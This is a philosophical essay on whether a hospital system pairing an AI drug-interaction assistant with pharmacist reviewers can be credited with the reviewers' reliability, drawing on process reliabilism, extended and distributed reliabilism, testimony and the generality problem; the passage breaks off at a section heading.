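# Whether a human-AI system can be credited with the reliability of its human reviewers and monitors

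## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often make more mistakes than their users can tolerate, so people often check the output before anyone acts on it. The AI system, the people who check or watch it, and the rules they follow then form a supervised system. Measurement only partly settles whether a supervised system counts as reliable when the AI system alone does not. The question also belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, because someone has to decide what a measured success rate applies to and what users are entitled to believe based on it.

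Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to answer clinicians' questions about drug interactions, such as whether a patient on a blood thinner may start a particular antibiotic. The system writes a draft, which is an unchecked answer, and 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. A pharmacist reviews the drafts and can pass a draft, withhold it or replace it with her own answer. Whatever reaches the clinician is the released output. Does a clinician who reads a released output rely on a source that is right 90% of the time, or on a better one?

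Whether the pharmacist's review raises the system's reliability above 90% depends on the pharmacist. Most people would say it does, and they may well be right. But if she approves drafts without reading them, the figure stays at 90%, and if she spoils more good drafts than she repairs bad ones, it falls. Even if it rises, the statement "the system is reliable" remains ambiguous.

### What "reliable" could be claimed of

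Someone who credits the hospital's arrangement with reliability may mean that few of the answers that reach clinicians are wrong. Anyone who can establish the right answers can test that claim by counting the errors. The speaker may instead mean that few of the AI system's drafts are wrong, or that the success is an achievement for which the machine, the pharmacist or the two together deserve credit.

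Suppose the pharmacist finds 90 of the 100 wrong drafts, replaces each with a correct answer and leaves the good drafts alone, so that clinicians see 10 wrong answers in 1,000. The released outputs are now right 99% of the time, but the AI system is still right 90% of the time. If the hospital needs answers that are right at least 95% of the time, the released outputs meet that requirement but the AI system alone does not. Confusing the two rates does harm when a second clinic buys the AI system because of the 99% figure and does not hire the pharmacist.

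The claim about achievement is also separate, because it concerns who deserves credit for a right answer. A clinician may receive a right answer because the draft was right and the pharmacist glanced at it, or because the draft was dangerous and the pharmacist rewrote it. Both cases add one to a count of right answers, but we would give the pharmacist more credit in the second.

### Reliability as a property of a process

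Process reliabilism is the main philosophical attempt to tie good belief to a success rate. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading theories of justification, despite its well-known problems. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrived at it by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, and we call the beliefs they produce unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce beliefs that are generally true, and we call those beliefs justified. Goldman therefore proposed that a belief is justified if the type of process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. Justification then comes in degrees, as reliability does. Someone who watched a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief about what it was than someone who glimpsed it in the far distance,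 because hasty looks at distant things are more often mistaken.

On this theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot defend it. Goldman counts a belief as justified, for example, when a person had compelling evidence for it years ago and has since forgotten all of it. The theory fits the clinician's position fairly well, because she cannot rework the pharmacology of every answer and may have little idea how any particular answer was produced.

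However, only types of process have success rates. A single answer about a single patient is either right or wrong, so calling it 99% reliable means treating it as a member of some class of answers. It could be classed with answers from this AI system, answers that this pharmacist released, answers about blood thinners or answers released at four in the morning, and each class may have a different error rate. Epistemologists call the problem of choosing the class the generality problem. Goldman raised it himself, and noted that a type so narrow that it has only one instance is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) takes from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, a man sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon. The process he used could be classed as vision, perception in general,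 or the visual experience of a maple on a sunny afternoon, and nothing in the event itself determines which type to use.

The word "tends" is also ambiguous. It can refer to how often results are true in the cases that actually arise, or to what would happen in other cases that could realistically have come up. Goldman left the choice open because people ordinarily expect the two to agree, but they can differ. If nobody asked the pharmacy in a given month about the combinations that the AI system handles worst, its record for that month would be excellent but a poor guide to how it would have done with harder questions. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, ties a high share of true results to justification and starts from a different requirement for knowledge, that the believer could not easily have formed a similar but false belief by the same method. She also insists that reliability is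 always relative to an environment. A birdwatcher who can pick out every robin in her own garden loses that ability on holiday in a place with a lookalike species, although her eyesight has not changed.

Goldman also imagined a world where a benevolent demon arranges events so that beliefs formed by wishful thinking usually come true. He was unsure whether wishful thinking would then be a source of justified belief. He considered accepting that it would, and he also considered judging a process only by how it performs where nobody is purposely arranging the world to fit or frustrate the beliefs. Like the demon, the pharmacist is an outside helper who makes a poor process succeed, but she does it by correcting the answers, whereas the demon changes the facts to make the beliefs true. This difference makes it much more natural to count her work as part of how the answers come to be right, but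 it gives no reason to credit that work to the AI system.

Goldman, "with some hesitation", limited the belief-forming process to what happens inside the believer's nervous system. Taken strictly, this limit would exclude both the AI system and the pharmacist from the clinician's process. A later theory, extended reliabilism, relaxes the limit by counting the speaker's thinking as well as the hearer's.

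### How reliable is reliable enough

Calling something "reliable" requires a cut-off for its success rate. Goldman declined to set one. He thought our ordinary idea of justification is vague on the point but clearly does not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts the threshold somewhere below 1.0 and presumably well above .50. By that standard, an AI system that is right 90% of the time might count as reliable without any pharmacist. The released outputs would count as reliable and the AI system would not only if the threshold were above 90% and no higher than 99%. A hospital therefore cannot check a claim of reliability unless the claim names a threshold.

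The right threshold depends on what the user will do with the answer. Some philosophers think that whether a person knows something also depends on what is at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* attributes this view to John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley and illustrates it with two men who want to know whether the bank opens on Saturday. One will die if he cannot repay the mob by then, and the other wants cash for his children's ice cream. A fairly clear memory that banks in town open on Saturdays may be enough for the second man to know this, but not the first.

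One can reject that view of knowledge and still need a variable threshold for action. Suppose the clinician could telephone a specialist who is always right. Let *p* be the share of released answers that are wrong, *L* the harm done by acting on a wrong one and *c* the burden of making the call. Skipping the call makes sense, on average, only when *pL* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *L* is less than *c*/*p*. That limit is ten times *c* when *p* is 10% and a hundred times *c* when *p* is 1%. A clinician asking whether a drug combination may cause mild nausea might accept either error rate, but one asking whether it could stop the patient's heart should probably accept neither. The relevant *p* is the error rate for questions of that kind, because the average over all 1,000 answers can be low even when the error rate on the few dangerous questions is high.

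### Testimony, and reasons not to believe it

In epistemology, testimony occurs whenever someone tells somebody something, not only in court. A belief rests on testimony when the hearer forms it by accepting what she was told. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify. Christopher Green's example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a computer-generated telephone call about suspicious activity on a credit card. The person who picks up can surely learn something from the call, and may be unable to distinguish it from a call by an employee. Green concludes that the resulting belief belongs in the same category as beliefs based on human testimony, because it has the same content and epistemic standing, and the hearer exercises the same ability in forming it. The opposing view is that telling is a speech act that requires a conscious speaker, so whatever the machine supplies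 needs another name.

This dispute may matter less in the hospital than it seems to. A pharmacist who has read a draft and stands behind it is vouching for the answer, whoever wrote it. If she approved the draft unread, she is vouching for it in name only, though the clinician sees the same screen either way.

A second dispute is over whether a hearer needs positive grounds for trusting a source. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume say she does, and past experience of the source being right is one example of such grounds. Those who follow Thomas Reid say she may accept what she hears by default, provided she has no reason to doubt it. A clinician on her first day, who has never seen the system's record, might therefore be justified in believing a released answer on Reid's view but not on Hume's. Both sides agree that reasons for doubt can remove justification.

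Such a reason is a defeater. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia as a child and that his memories of being seven are inventions. Jones has every reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories, which are genuine. His beliefs seem unjustified even though a reliable process produced them. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. A clinician might likewise read in a hospital bulletin that one draft in ten is wrong, with no mention of the pharmacist. The released answers are right 99% of the time, but by her own evidence they are not reliable enough for a dangerous prescription. If she relies on one anyway, she is no more justified than Jones.

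If a later bulletin describes the review and its results, her doubt should disappear, because the new information defeats the defeater. This creates a difficulty for Goldman's condition, because reasoning from the first bulletin alone would still have led her to drop the belief, and that reasoning is still available to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Lyons and Beddor have both raised the general difficulty. It gives us reason to doubt Goldman's description of defeaters, but not their existence.

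Besides the doubts a person actually has, epistemologists recognise doubts she would have had if she had done her epistemic duty. If a clinician never opens the bulletins, the doubts they would have raised still count against her belief. More contentiously, some hold that a fact can defeat a belief even when the believer is unaware of it. Suppose the pharmacist properly checks one of the night's drafts and releases the rest unread, and the clinician happens to open the checked one. On the strict view, she does not learn from it that the combination is safe, because she could easily have opened one of the others. Fricker leans the other way. In her example, Cyril's wife Maud is usually working late when she says she is, but sometimes she is with a lover and lies about it expertly. Fricker argues that on the honest evenings Cyril knows where Maud was, even though he would have believed the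 lie. Once he finds out about the affair, he loses that knowledge, even on honest evenings. If Fricker is right, a clinician can learn from a well-checked answer in a badly run pharmacy until somebody tells her how badly it is run.

### Reviewers and monitors

The pharmacist is a reviewer because she examines a draft before its release and can pass, withhold or replace it. A monitor is a person who watches a system or source and can step in, but does not necessarily examine every output. The hospital might also employ a medication-safety officer who monitors the AI system by reading a sample of released answers each week and following up complaints, and who can switch the system off. This officer will never see most of the answers that clinicians receive. The fact that the officer has not intervened supports those unseen answers only if the officer would have noticed a problem and acted in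 time. A reviewer's approval also provides little support if she did not read the draft, but it does apply to the particular answer.

Writers on testimony often use "monitoring" to mean that the hearer watches the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. According to Fricker, when false statements are a real possibility, successful monitoring requires a filter that would block belief in every false statement the hearer might easily encounter. How good the filter must be depends on how common false statements are and how hard they are to detect. Fricker grants that experimental subjects do poorly at detecting liars from their manner alone, but replies that in ordinary life people also use what they know about the speaker's record, role and motives.

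A pharmacist who removes wrong drafts before release leaves the clinician fewer wrong answers to filter out. This helps because the clinician has little basis for judging the answers herself. She can't study a speaker's manner in a written answer, and if she knew enough pharmacology to spot the mistake, she would seldom have needed to ask. She therefore has to rely on what she knows about how the hospital produces its answers.

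## Deciding what belongs to the process: speakers and machines

Pharmacologists wrote texts, engineers trained the AI system on them, the system drafted an answer, and the pharmacist passed or replaced the draft. The clinician then read the released answer and believed it. Anyone assessing the reliability of the process behind her belief must first decide which of these steps belong to that process.

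Process reliabilists cannot ignore the history, because Goldman built the theory on the claim that a belief's causes make it justified or unjustified. He argued for this by finding counterexamples to principles that leave causes out, such as the principle that a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. Goldman imagines Nelson, who arrives at a complex mathematical truth through hopelessly muddled reasoning. A mathematical truth cannot be false, so nobody could be wrong in believing it, yet Nelson's belief is unjustified because of how he came by it. But the causes of the clinician's belief also include the hospital's electricity supply. The quality of the power station has no bearing on whether she is justified, so reliabilists need a way to pick out the causes that affect justification.

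### The limit at the believer's own mind

Goldman counted only what happens inside the believer, writing that justification seems to depend on "how a cognizer deals with his environmental input". The philosopher Sanford Goldberg attacks this limit in his book *Relying on Others* (2010). He calls the limit "process individualism", and he calls process reliabilism with this limit "orthodox reliabilism". Malmgren (2011), in a review also titled *Relying on Others*, points out that the limit needs careful wording, since other people's thinking obviously helps cause many of our beliefs. The orthodox claim has to be that the processes whose reliability decides whether a belief is justified all take place in the believer's head.

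An orthodox reliabilist can still acknowledge what the pharmacist does. The clinician's own process is to read an answer on the hospital's screen and accept it, and the pharmacist's corrections raise its success rate from 90% to 99%. Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, describes the traditional reliabilist view as treating speakers and instruments as background conditions, which can affect how reliable a process is without being parts of it. On that view, the pharmacist helps the clinician roughly as good lighting helps someone to recognise a face. On Goldberg's alternative, extended reliabilism, the pharmacist's thinking is part of the process. The two views are most likely to differ when a source is much worse than is usual for its kind.

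### A liar who tells the truth by mistake

Goldberg begins with two hearers who each believe something true because a speaker told them. One speaker is competent and sincere. The other wants to mislead her hearer but has her facts wrong, so she accidentally tells the truth. According to *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (Gerken 2012), both sides of the dispute agree that the honest speaker's hearer gains knowledge and the liar's hearer does not.

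Goldberg thinks the liar's hearer lacks justification, because the process behind her belief includes the liar's unreliable thinking. Orthodox reliabilists can reply that she is justified but that her belief is true by luck. Epistemologists call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In an example that Gerken takes from Roderick Chisholm, someone sees a rock that looks exactly like a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is out of sight.

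Orthodox reliabilists distinguish global from local reliability to explain why the liar's hearer is justified but does not know. Malmgren roughly defines a process as globally reliable if it does well across the situations in which people ordinarily use it, and as locally reliable if it does well in situations relevantly like the one at hand. Accepting testimony is globally reliable in a mostly honest society, so the hearer is justified, but it is locally unreliable in the company of a liar, so she does not know.

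Goldberg thinks this explanation commits its defenders to more than they realise. According to another review titled *Relying on Others* (Machuca 2012), Goldberg starts from their admission that whether the hearer knows depends on how reliable the testimony is. A reliabilist has to explain the reliability of testimony by the speaker's cognitive processes, so the hearer's knowledge depends partly on the speaker's thinking. Orthodox reliabilists can then keep that thinking out of the hearer's justification only by treating it as part of the hearer's surroundings. Goldberg thinks it belongs to the process that forms the hearer's belief, which he calls the extendedness hypothesis. The hypothesis is about whose thinking we should assess when we ask whether the hearer is justified. It does not imply that the speaker is part of the hearer's mind, and Malmgren notes that Goldberg stays neutral on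 whether minds can extend in that way.

Malmgren doubts that the admission about knowledge counts against the orthodox view of justification. Almost everyone agrees that knowledge depends on things outside the knower, and justification may well differ from knowledge in this respect. She also finds Goldman's remark appealing. How a believer handles the information that reaches her does seem to bear on whether she is justified, and it is much less obvious that somebody else's handling of it should. Her point has some force in the hospital, where nobody would criticise a careful clinician because a pharmacist lied to her. But reliabilists have never equated justification with being beyond criticism, so intuitions about the believer's conduct are an uncertain guide to where they should set the limits of the process.

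### The analogy with memory

Goldberg's main argument for the extendedness hypothesis draws on how reliabilists assess memory. Suppose a clinician believed a baseless rumour years ago that two drugs are safe together, and now remembers it perfectly. Her belief is still no better than the rumour. Reliabilists therefore assess a remembered belief by both how she first formed it and how she recalls it. Goldman calls memory and inference belief-dependent because they take beliefs as inputs, and Goldberg explains the reason for this category with the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Goldman contrasts these processes with belief-independent ones such as perception.

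It would not help to judge the remembered belief only by whether the clinician has good reason to trust her memory. Michaelian reports Goldberg's reply that a belief with an unreliable origin remains unjustified whatever she now thinks about her memory. Goldberg explains that she is relying on her past self as a source of information. Machuca describes the general principle Goldberg draws from this, that an assessment of a belief should cover all the cognitive processing the believer relies on to form and sustain it. A clinician who accepts the pharmacist's answer relies on the pharmacist much as she relies on her past self when she remembers.

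Testimony does not fit Goldman's category of belief-dependent processes, because its input is a statement and not a belief. Goldberg therefore widens the category to include processes he calls quasi-belief-dependent, and Gerken quotes the three conditions that such a process must meet. First, the reliability of its outputs must depend on the reliability of its inputs. Second, it must therefore have inputs whose reliability we can assess. Third, each input must itself be the output of a cognitive process of a type whose reliability we can also assess.

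The clinician's acceptance of reviewed answers meets these conditions. Suppose she accepts every right answer she reads and knows enough to reject half of the wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right in the first pharmacy, she forms 900 true beliefs and 50 false ones, so about 94.7% of her beliefs are true. If 990 are right in the second, she forms 990 true beliefs and 5 false ones, so about 99.5% are true. She is no more discerning in the second pharmacy than in the first. Her beliefs are more often true because the pharmacist's thinking has made the answers better.

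However, someone can accept this arithmetic without moving the boundary of the process. Fricker also compares testimony with memory and treats each as having two stages that must fit together. If people often stored false memories, they would need a strict check when recalling them, just as hearers need a filter for false statements. But she is "as yet unconvinced" by Goldberg's proposal to treat speaker and hearer as a single process. Both agree that the hearer's success depends on the speaker, so Goldberg needs the analogy with memory to show more than this dependence.

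### Where the analogy strains

Gerken's main objection to the analogy is that memory stays within one person. Someone who forms a belief carelessly and later remembers it used the careless process herself, whereas someone deceived by an undetectable liar may have done nothing unreliable. An orthodox reliabilist can therefore count the origin of a remembered belief as part of the process and leave out the origin of a statement, because only the first belongs to the believer. Gerken suspects that Goldberg has tailored the wider category to include testimony. Goldberg would deny that it matters whose process it was, but then the analogy will persuade only those who already agree with him on that.

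Gerken and Malmgren both add that perception meets the three conditions, which would make it quasi-belief-dependent too. When someone sees a tablet on a table, her visual system first builds a representation of the scene, and we can ask how reliably it does so. Her belief that the tablet is there depends on that representation. Michaelian does not find the objection pressing. He cites evidence that people's beliefs can influence what they see, in which case perception may be belief-dependent anyway. The damage seems limited in any case, because the visual system is inside the perceiver, so including it would not extend the process outside her head. But Goldberg loses the contrast between memory and perception, which he needs if he wants to argue that testimony belongs with memory.

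Malmgren also objects that statements, unlike beliefs, cannot be justified or unjustified. Memory and inference take beliefs as inputs, and it is natural to think that a belief's justification, or lack of it, carries over to whatever the believer derives from it. There may be rules about what people should assert, but she thinks these rules govern the belief that the speaker claims to express. Goldberg could answer that a statement can at least come from a reliable source, and that for a reliabilist justification consists in reliability. The answer is reasonable, but it gives up part of the likeness between statements and remembered beliefs on which his argument depends.

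Malmgren also thinks that the hypothesis would extend the process to people who have told the believer nothing. Suppose she sees someone running furiously from a beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming. The reliability of her conclusion depends on how reliably the runner formed his beliefs, though he has told her nothing. Similarly, an archaeologist who finds tunnels under a village and infers that neighbouring tribes sometimes attacked it depends on what the villagers believed. Malmgren then imagines her grandson, about sixty years from now, believing a news report about an environmental disaster. He chooses his news sources by methods she taught him, so the reliability of his belief may depend on the reliability of hers, although she never told him anything about the disaster.

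Goldberg does not always extend the process to the other people a believer relies on. Machuca gives the example of beliefs based on silence, as when a clinician concludes that nobody has recalled a drug because she would have heard by now. Goldberg treats this as the clinician's own inference, and treats the institutions that would have informed her as background. Malmgren does not think Goldberg's reasons for treating such beliefs differently apply to the runner, the villagers or the grandparent. If they do not, it is hard to see why the clinician's process should include the pharmacist but exclude the lecturer who once taught her which databases to trust.

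### Testimony that is not quite good enough

Malmgren thinks that if the analogy with memory fails, the extendedness hypothesis rests on one remaining case. In this case, a speaker glances at what looks like a familiar object, some distance away, partly obscured and in poor light. She believes she recognises it, she is right, and she sincerely tells someone else. The way she formed the belief was slightly less reliable than knowledge requires, though not irresponsible. Goldberg adds that the speaker is otherwise highly reliable, as are the other people the hearer might have learned things from.

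Goldberg holds that the hearer does not gain knowledge, and he argues that orthodox reliabilists cannot explain why. Accepting this speaker's word is generally reliable, and there are no liars nearby to make it locally unreliable, so he sees no reason to call this a Gettier case. If the hearer has a true belief and no Gettier-style bad luck but still lacks knowledge, she must lack justification. The only defect is in the speaker's glance, so the glance must be part of the process that decides whether the hearer is justified.

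Gerken replies that orthodox reliabilists can treat this speaker as they already treat the liar. If an undetectable liar can prevent a hearer from knowing without making her unjustified, an honest speaker whose evidence was slightly too weak should be able to do the same. He suggests that they might add a third kind of reliability, which concerns how someone formed one particular belief. A driver who happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of fakes would have this reliability by luck, even though his way of recognising barns is locally unreliable. The speaker who glanced at the object would fall just short of it. Gerken is tentative because reliability normally belongs to types of process, not single events, but his main reply does not depend on this suggestion.

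Malmgren says that she has no stable intuition about whether the hearer lacks knowledge. Her hesitation seems right. If a normally excellent pharmacist passes a correct draft after checking it very slightly too hastily, few people will have a firm view about whether the clinician now knows the answer. Reliabilists admit that their threshold is vague, so a case just below it is a weak basis for moving the boundary of the process.

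The case may also support too broad a conclusion. Malmgren argues that if a slightly weak source makes the hearer unjustified, a much weaker one must do so too, and then Goldberg cannot treat any hearer of unreliable testimony as justified but unlucky. Suppose the person who mistook the rock for a sheep tells a friend that there is a sheep in the field. Both seem to have justified beliefs that are true by luck. Malmgren suspects that Goldberg would want to agree, but does not see how he could.

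### The doctor who fakes the test

Frederick Schmitt's objection, which Gerken discusses at length, uses a case closer to the hospital example. A doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and tells her that she certainly has it, and she believes him. In a second version, the test only looks thorough, and the doctor is guessing. In a third, the patient hallucinates both the test and the doctor. Schmitt thinks that the second patient is as justified as the first, and that perhaps the third is too. On the extendedness hypothesis, neither the second nor the third is justified.

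Goldberg replies that Schmitt's verdict rests only on the patient's inability to tell the situations apart. He argues that this should not satisfy a reliabilist, because it breaks the connection between being justified and being likely to be right. He also considers the suggestion that two patients are equally justified if they are equally responsible in what they accept. Gerken agrees that responsibility alone would be an inadequate basis for a reliabilist, but he offers a better one. If doctors in the patient's society are generally right about medical matters, believing them about such matters is a globally reliable process, and one fraud does not change that. The patient need not know how reliable doctors are. The hallucinating patient's case differs because her own faculties have malfunctioned.

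In the hospital, the guessing doctor corresponds to a pharmacist who approves drafts unread. Suppose ten pharmacists share the 1,000 questions equally. Nine of them work carefully and each let through one wrong answer in 100. The tenth reads nothing, so all 10 of her wrong drafts reach clinicians. That makes 19 wrong answers in 1,000, so 98.1% of the released answers are right. If justification requires 95% reliability, then on Gerken's version of the orthodox view every clinician who accepts a released answer is justified, including those who rely on the tenth pharmacist. Goldberg would say that the clinicians who rely on her are not justified, because the process behind their beliefs is right only 90% of the time.

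Gerken's defence shows that a reliabilist can accept Schmitt's verdict, and most people would probably judge the clinicians the same way. But the verdict would be a poor reason for the hospital to keep the tenth pharmacist. An orthodox reliabilist can agree, since accepting answers is locally unreliable wherever she is on duty. On either view, to know whether a particular clinician has learned anything from a particular answer, one has to find out who reviewed it and how.

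### Instruments and AI systems

We have not yet settled whether the AI system belongs to the process. In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg (2012) defends including speakers but excluding any "mere mechanism, such as a clock". As Michaelian reconstructs the argument, a speaker is a subject whom we can call rational or irrational, responsible or irresponsible. We cannot sensibly call a clock any of these things. Goldberg needs a criterion of this kind because information processing goes on everywhere, and we could not assess a process that included a belief's whole causal history.

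Goldberg illustrates the difference between responsibility and reliability with Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance. Goldberg thinks Norman's beliefs are defective because he holds them irresponsibly. Michaelian points out that a reliabilist could deny that they are defective. He also rejects the claim that we cannot assess instruments, because to call a thermometer unreliable is to criticise it by an epistemic standard, even though we hold people to further standards. He thinks the limits of a process should depend on its own features, whatever kinds of criticism we are willing to make of its parts.

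Michaelian's own argument relies on two cases. In the first, someone who has been indoors all day asks a person who has just come in how warm it is outside, hears that it is about 35°C, and believes it. In the second, she reads 35°C on a thermometer through the window and believes that. In both cases, her belief seems better or worse depending on how reliable her source is. Michaelian concludes that if we include the speaker's thinking in the process, we should also include the workings of the thermometer, unless we have a strong reason not to. He calls this view distributed reliabilism.

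Michaelian himself concludes only that, if we should accept extended reliabilism, we should go on to accept distributed reliabilism. An orthodox reliabilist can agree that the person and the thermometer deserve the same treatment and treat both as background to the process. The two cases therefore challenge Goldberg, who treats them differently, but not Goldman. All the objections to including speakers still apply to including machines. Goldberg still holds that reliance on a speaker is special, and argues in *Testimonial reliance* (2024) that most mainstream theories of testimony cannot represent what is distinctive about it.

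Michaelian still needs his own criterion for what belongs to the process, and he suggests information processing. A tree's rings carry information about its age but don't process it, so the tree is part of the background, while an instrument that calculates the tree's age would be part of the process. An AI system that composes answers about drug interactions clearly meets this criterion. Michaelian remarks that even a search engine does more than pass information along, because it selects pages and filters out unreliable results. The AI system also determines the wording of the answer. It is less clear whether the system would meet Goldberg's criterion. A clinician can call its stated reasons careless or inconsistent, which she could never say of a clock, but she may be criticising only the text rather than a thinker that produced it.

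If Goldberg's criterion does exclude the AI system, then whenever the pharmacist passes a draft unchanged, the process oddly includes her reading of the draft but not the computation that determined every word of it. Distributed reliabilism avoids this by including both. Michaelian adds that we can treat the whole as one process and still study its parts, so the hospital can ask how often the drafts are wrong and how many errors the pharmacist catches.

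Information processing cannot be the only requirement, since the runner on the beach and Malmgren's grandson's teacher were processing information too. Michaelian says that an instrument belongs to the process when it plays roughly the role of a speaker, by passing on the information that the believer then accepts. This would exclude the runner, the villagers and the grandparent, because none of them supplied the content of the belief. It would also help with a case Michaelian discusses, in which Temp reads a broken thermometer that gives random figures while a hidden helper heats or cools the room to match them. Temp's beliefs are true, but he does not seem to know the temperature. Michaelian suggests that a process that includes the broken thermometer is unreliable, and that this explains what is wrong with Temp's beliefs.

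The explanation works only if the helper is not part of the process, because the thermometer and the helper together never fail. The requirement about content gives a reason to exclude him, since he changes the room's temperature but passes no content on to Temp. The pharmacist does pass content on, because she decides what the clinician will read. On this interpretation, she belongs to the process, but the medication-safety officer, who samples answers after their release, does not.

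Other criteria would count different parts of the hospital as belonging to the process, and Michaelian does not argue for choosing his own. He mentions one from S. Orestis Palermos that requires continuous interaction in both directions. A pharmacist who questions the AI system and revises the draft with it might meet this requirement, but a clinician who reads one finished answer would not. Fricker generally keeps the process inside the believer, but she makes an exception for a device that always accompanies the believer. She gives the example of glasses and thinks a lie detector that someone carried everywhere might also qualify. An AI system on every ward could perhaps meet that condition more easily than a pharmacist who leaves after a shift.

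Even on the most generous of these views, the justified belief is the clinician's. Michaelian says he will not argue that a large system of people and machines can itself have knowledge. He turns to reliabilism partly because he thinks theories that tie knowledge to the believer's own credit handle this sort of help badly.

### The generality problem

Even if everyone agreed on the boundary, they could still disagree about which class of answers the success rate should describe, because of the generality problem. Suppose a clinician reads an answer that the pharmacist released at the end of a night shift. It was one of 100 night-time answers among the usual 1,000. The AI system got 10 of those 100 wrong, the same rate as by day, but the tired pharmacist caught only 4 of the errors and released the other 6. She released 4 errors among the remaining 900 answers, so the total number of released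 errors is still 10.

| Type of process | Answers | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by this model | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Answer by this model after review | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Answer after review by a tired pharmacist | 100 | 6 | 94% |

Each description fits the answer on the clinician's screen, and the counts are all correct. If the hospital requires 95% reliability, the process is reliable under the middle description and unreliable under the other two. Including the pharmacist in the process gives us a reason to reject "answer by this model", which leaves out her contribution, but it doesn't help us choose between "after review" and "after review by a tired pharmacist".

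The case of the ten pharmacists poses the same difficulty for Goldberg's verdict. The clinicians who relied on the careless pharmacist were unjustified only if we class her approvals by themselves. If we class them with the approvals of all the hospital's pharmacists, the extended process is right 98.1% of the time and those clinicians are justified. Gerken and Malmgren both note that Goldberg sets the generality problem aside, and Malmgren reports that Goldberg wants his account not to depend on any particular solution to it. That is understandable, since orthodox reliabilists have the same problem, but it means we cannot determine from extended reliabilism alone whether a given clinician is justified.

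Some philosophers think there is no general solution, and Fricker names Timothy Williamson as one of them. In one of her own examples, her garage mechanic is reliable about her car but hopeless at giving directions, and she would believe him on either subject. Her method is unreliable if it is to believe whatever the mechanic says, but reliable if it is to believe what he says about cars. Narrower types usually make it easier for a belief to count as reliably formed, although the tired pharmacist is an exception.

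Fricker rules out defining the method as learning from a person who knows. That method can never produce a false belief, and she calls the definition "a cheap trick". The hospital would be using the same trick if it advertised the success rate of "answers that the pharmacist checked correctly". A type is useful only if people can recognise it before they find out whether the answer was right. Goldman's emphasis on causes suggests that the type should also mention only features that affect how the answer came about. It could mention the pharmacist's tiredness, which changes how many errors she finds, but not the colour of her coat.

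These restrictions still leave several types, and the purpose of the judgement can narrow them further. The 99% figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to keep the arrangement for another year, because it will release answers at all hours, provided the mix of day and night work stays the same. If a clinician can see from the time stamp that her answer came through at four in the morning, she has good reason to use the 94% figure, particularly if an error could kill the patient. But that figure comes from only 6 errors in 100 answers. If those answers are a fair sample of night-time work, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%, so the hospital does not yet know whether its night-time answers meet the 95% requirement.

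## Monitors the user never sees

The hospital's 99% and 94% figures both reflect work that clinicians do not see. Of every 1,000 drafts, the pharmacist replaces 90 and passes 910 unchanged, including 10 wrong ones that she misses. A clinician who receives one of those 910 answers reads only the AI system's words and, unless the screen mentions the review, cannot tell that anyone checked them. The arguments for counting speakers as part of the process concern people whose word the hearer takes. A clinician who has never heard of the pharmacist is not taking her word for anything, so those arguments do not settle whether an approval the clinician never sees is part of the process that produced her belief.

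Small children are the closest case in the philosophical literature. They seem to believe almost anything people tell them, while the adults around them screen much of what the children hear.

### Children who believe what they hear

Suppose a grandmother tells a three-year-old that the berries on a bush are poisonous. The child believes her, and many epistemologists would say that the child now knows it. But the child would have believed her brother just as readily if he had told her the berries were sweets. Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, argues that such children cause trouble for both main traditions in the theory of testimony. Small children cannot supply the positive grounds that Hume's followers require. Reid's followers require only that the hearer have no defeaters, or reasons for doubt, but a child too young to understand such reasons meets this condition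 only in the way that an inanimate object does.

Goldberg divides the problem into two challenges. The defeater challenge is to explain how children can satisfy a ban on defeaters when they are too immature to have or appreciate reasons. The extension challenge is to give a principled account of which children know what they are told, and under what conditions. He thinks meeting these challenges takes more than externalism, the view that what turns a true belief into knowledge may lie outside the believer's awareness. An externalist can excuse the child from knowing why her grandmother is reliable, but must still deal with her willingness to believe her brother.

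Goldberg's solution is to enlarge the process behind the child's belief. In a passage that Shieber quotes in *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, he writes that the process "extends to include aspects of the child's social environment", in particular the "coherence-monitoring" done by adult guardians. They compare what she hears with what they already know and can step in when the two conflict. This gives Goldberg an answer to the defeater challenge, because the adults can appreciate reasons for doubt that the child cannot. It also helps with the extension challenge, because a child whose guardians filter well can know what she is told while a child in a household of practical jokers cannot, even if both believe everything they hear. A mother who overhears the remark about the berries and lets it stand contributes to the child's knowledge, much as the pharmacist contributes to the user's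 when she passes a good draft.

Greco, in *Discrimination and Testimonial Knowledge* (2007), argues that the problem extends beyond small children and their caregivers. He rejects several solutions, including Goldberg's, and holds that knowledge has a social dimension that epistemologists had overlooked. If he is right about the problem's scope, an exception for children is too narrow, because many adults are as undiscriminating about drug chemistry as the child is about berries.

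The philosopher Joshua Orozco thinks Goldberg's and Greco's explanations both fail. He traces the puzzle to a hidden assumption that children and adults must meet the same standard for knowing something from testimony. If knowledge depends on intellectual skill, as he suggests, we can expect less of a child than of an adult.

Small children may be slightly less credulous than philosophers in this debate assume. Graham (2018), in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, discusses growing evidence from developmental psychology that children trust some people more than others. He denies that this evidence rescues the requirement for positive grounds. Some selectivity would make children better filters than they are in the puzzle, but it would not make their guardians' filtering redundant.

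### From children to clinicians

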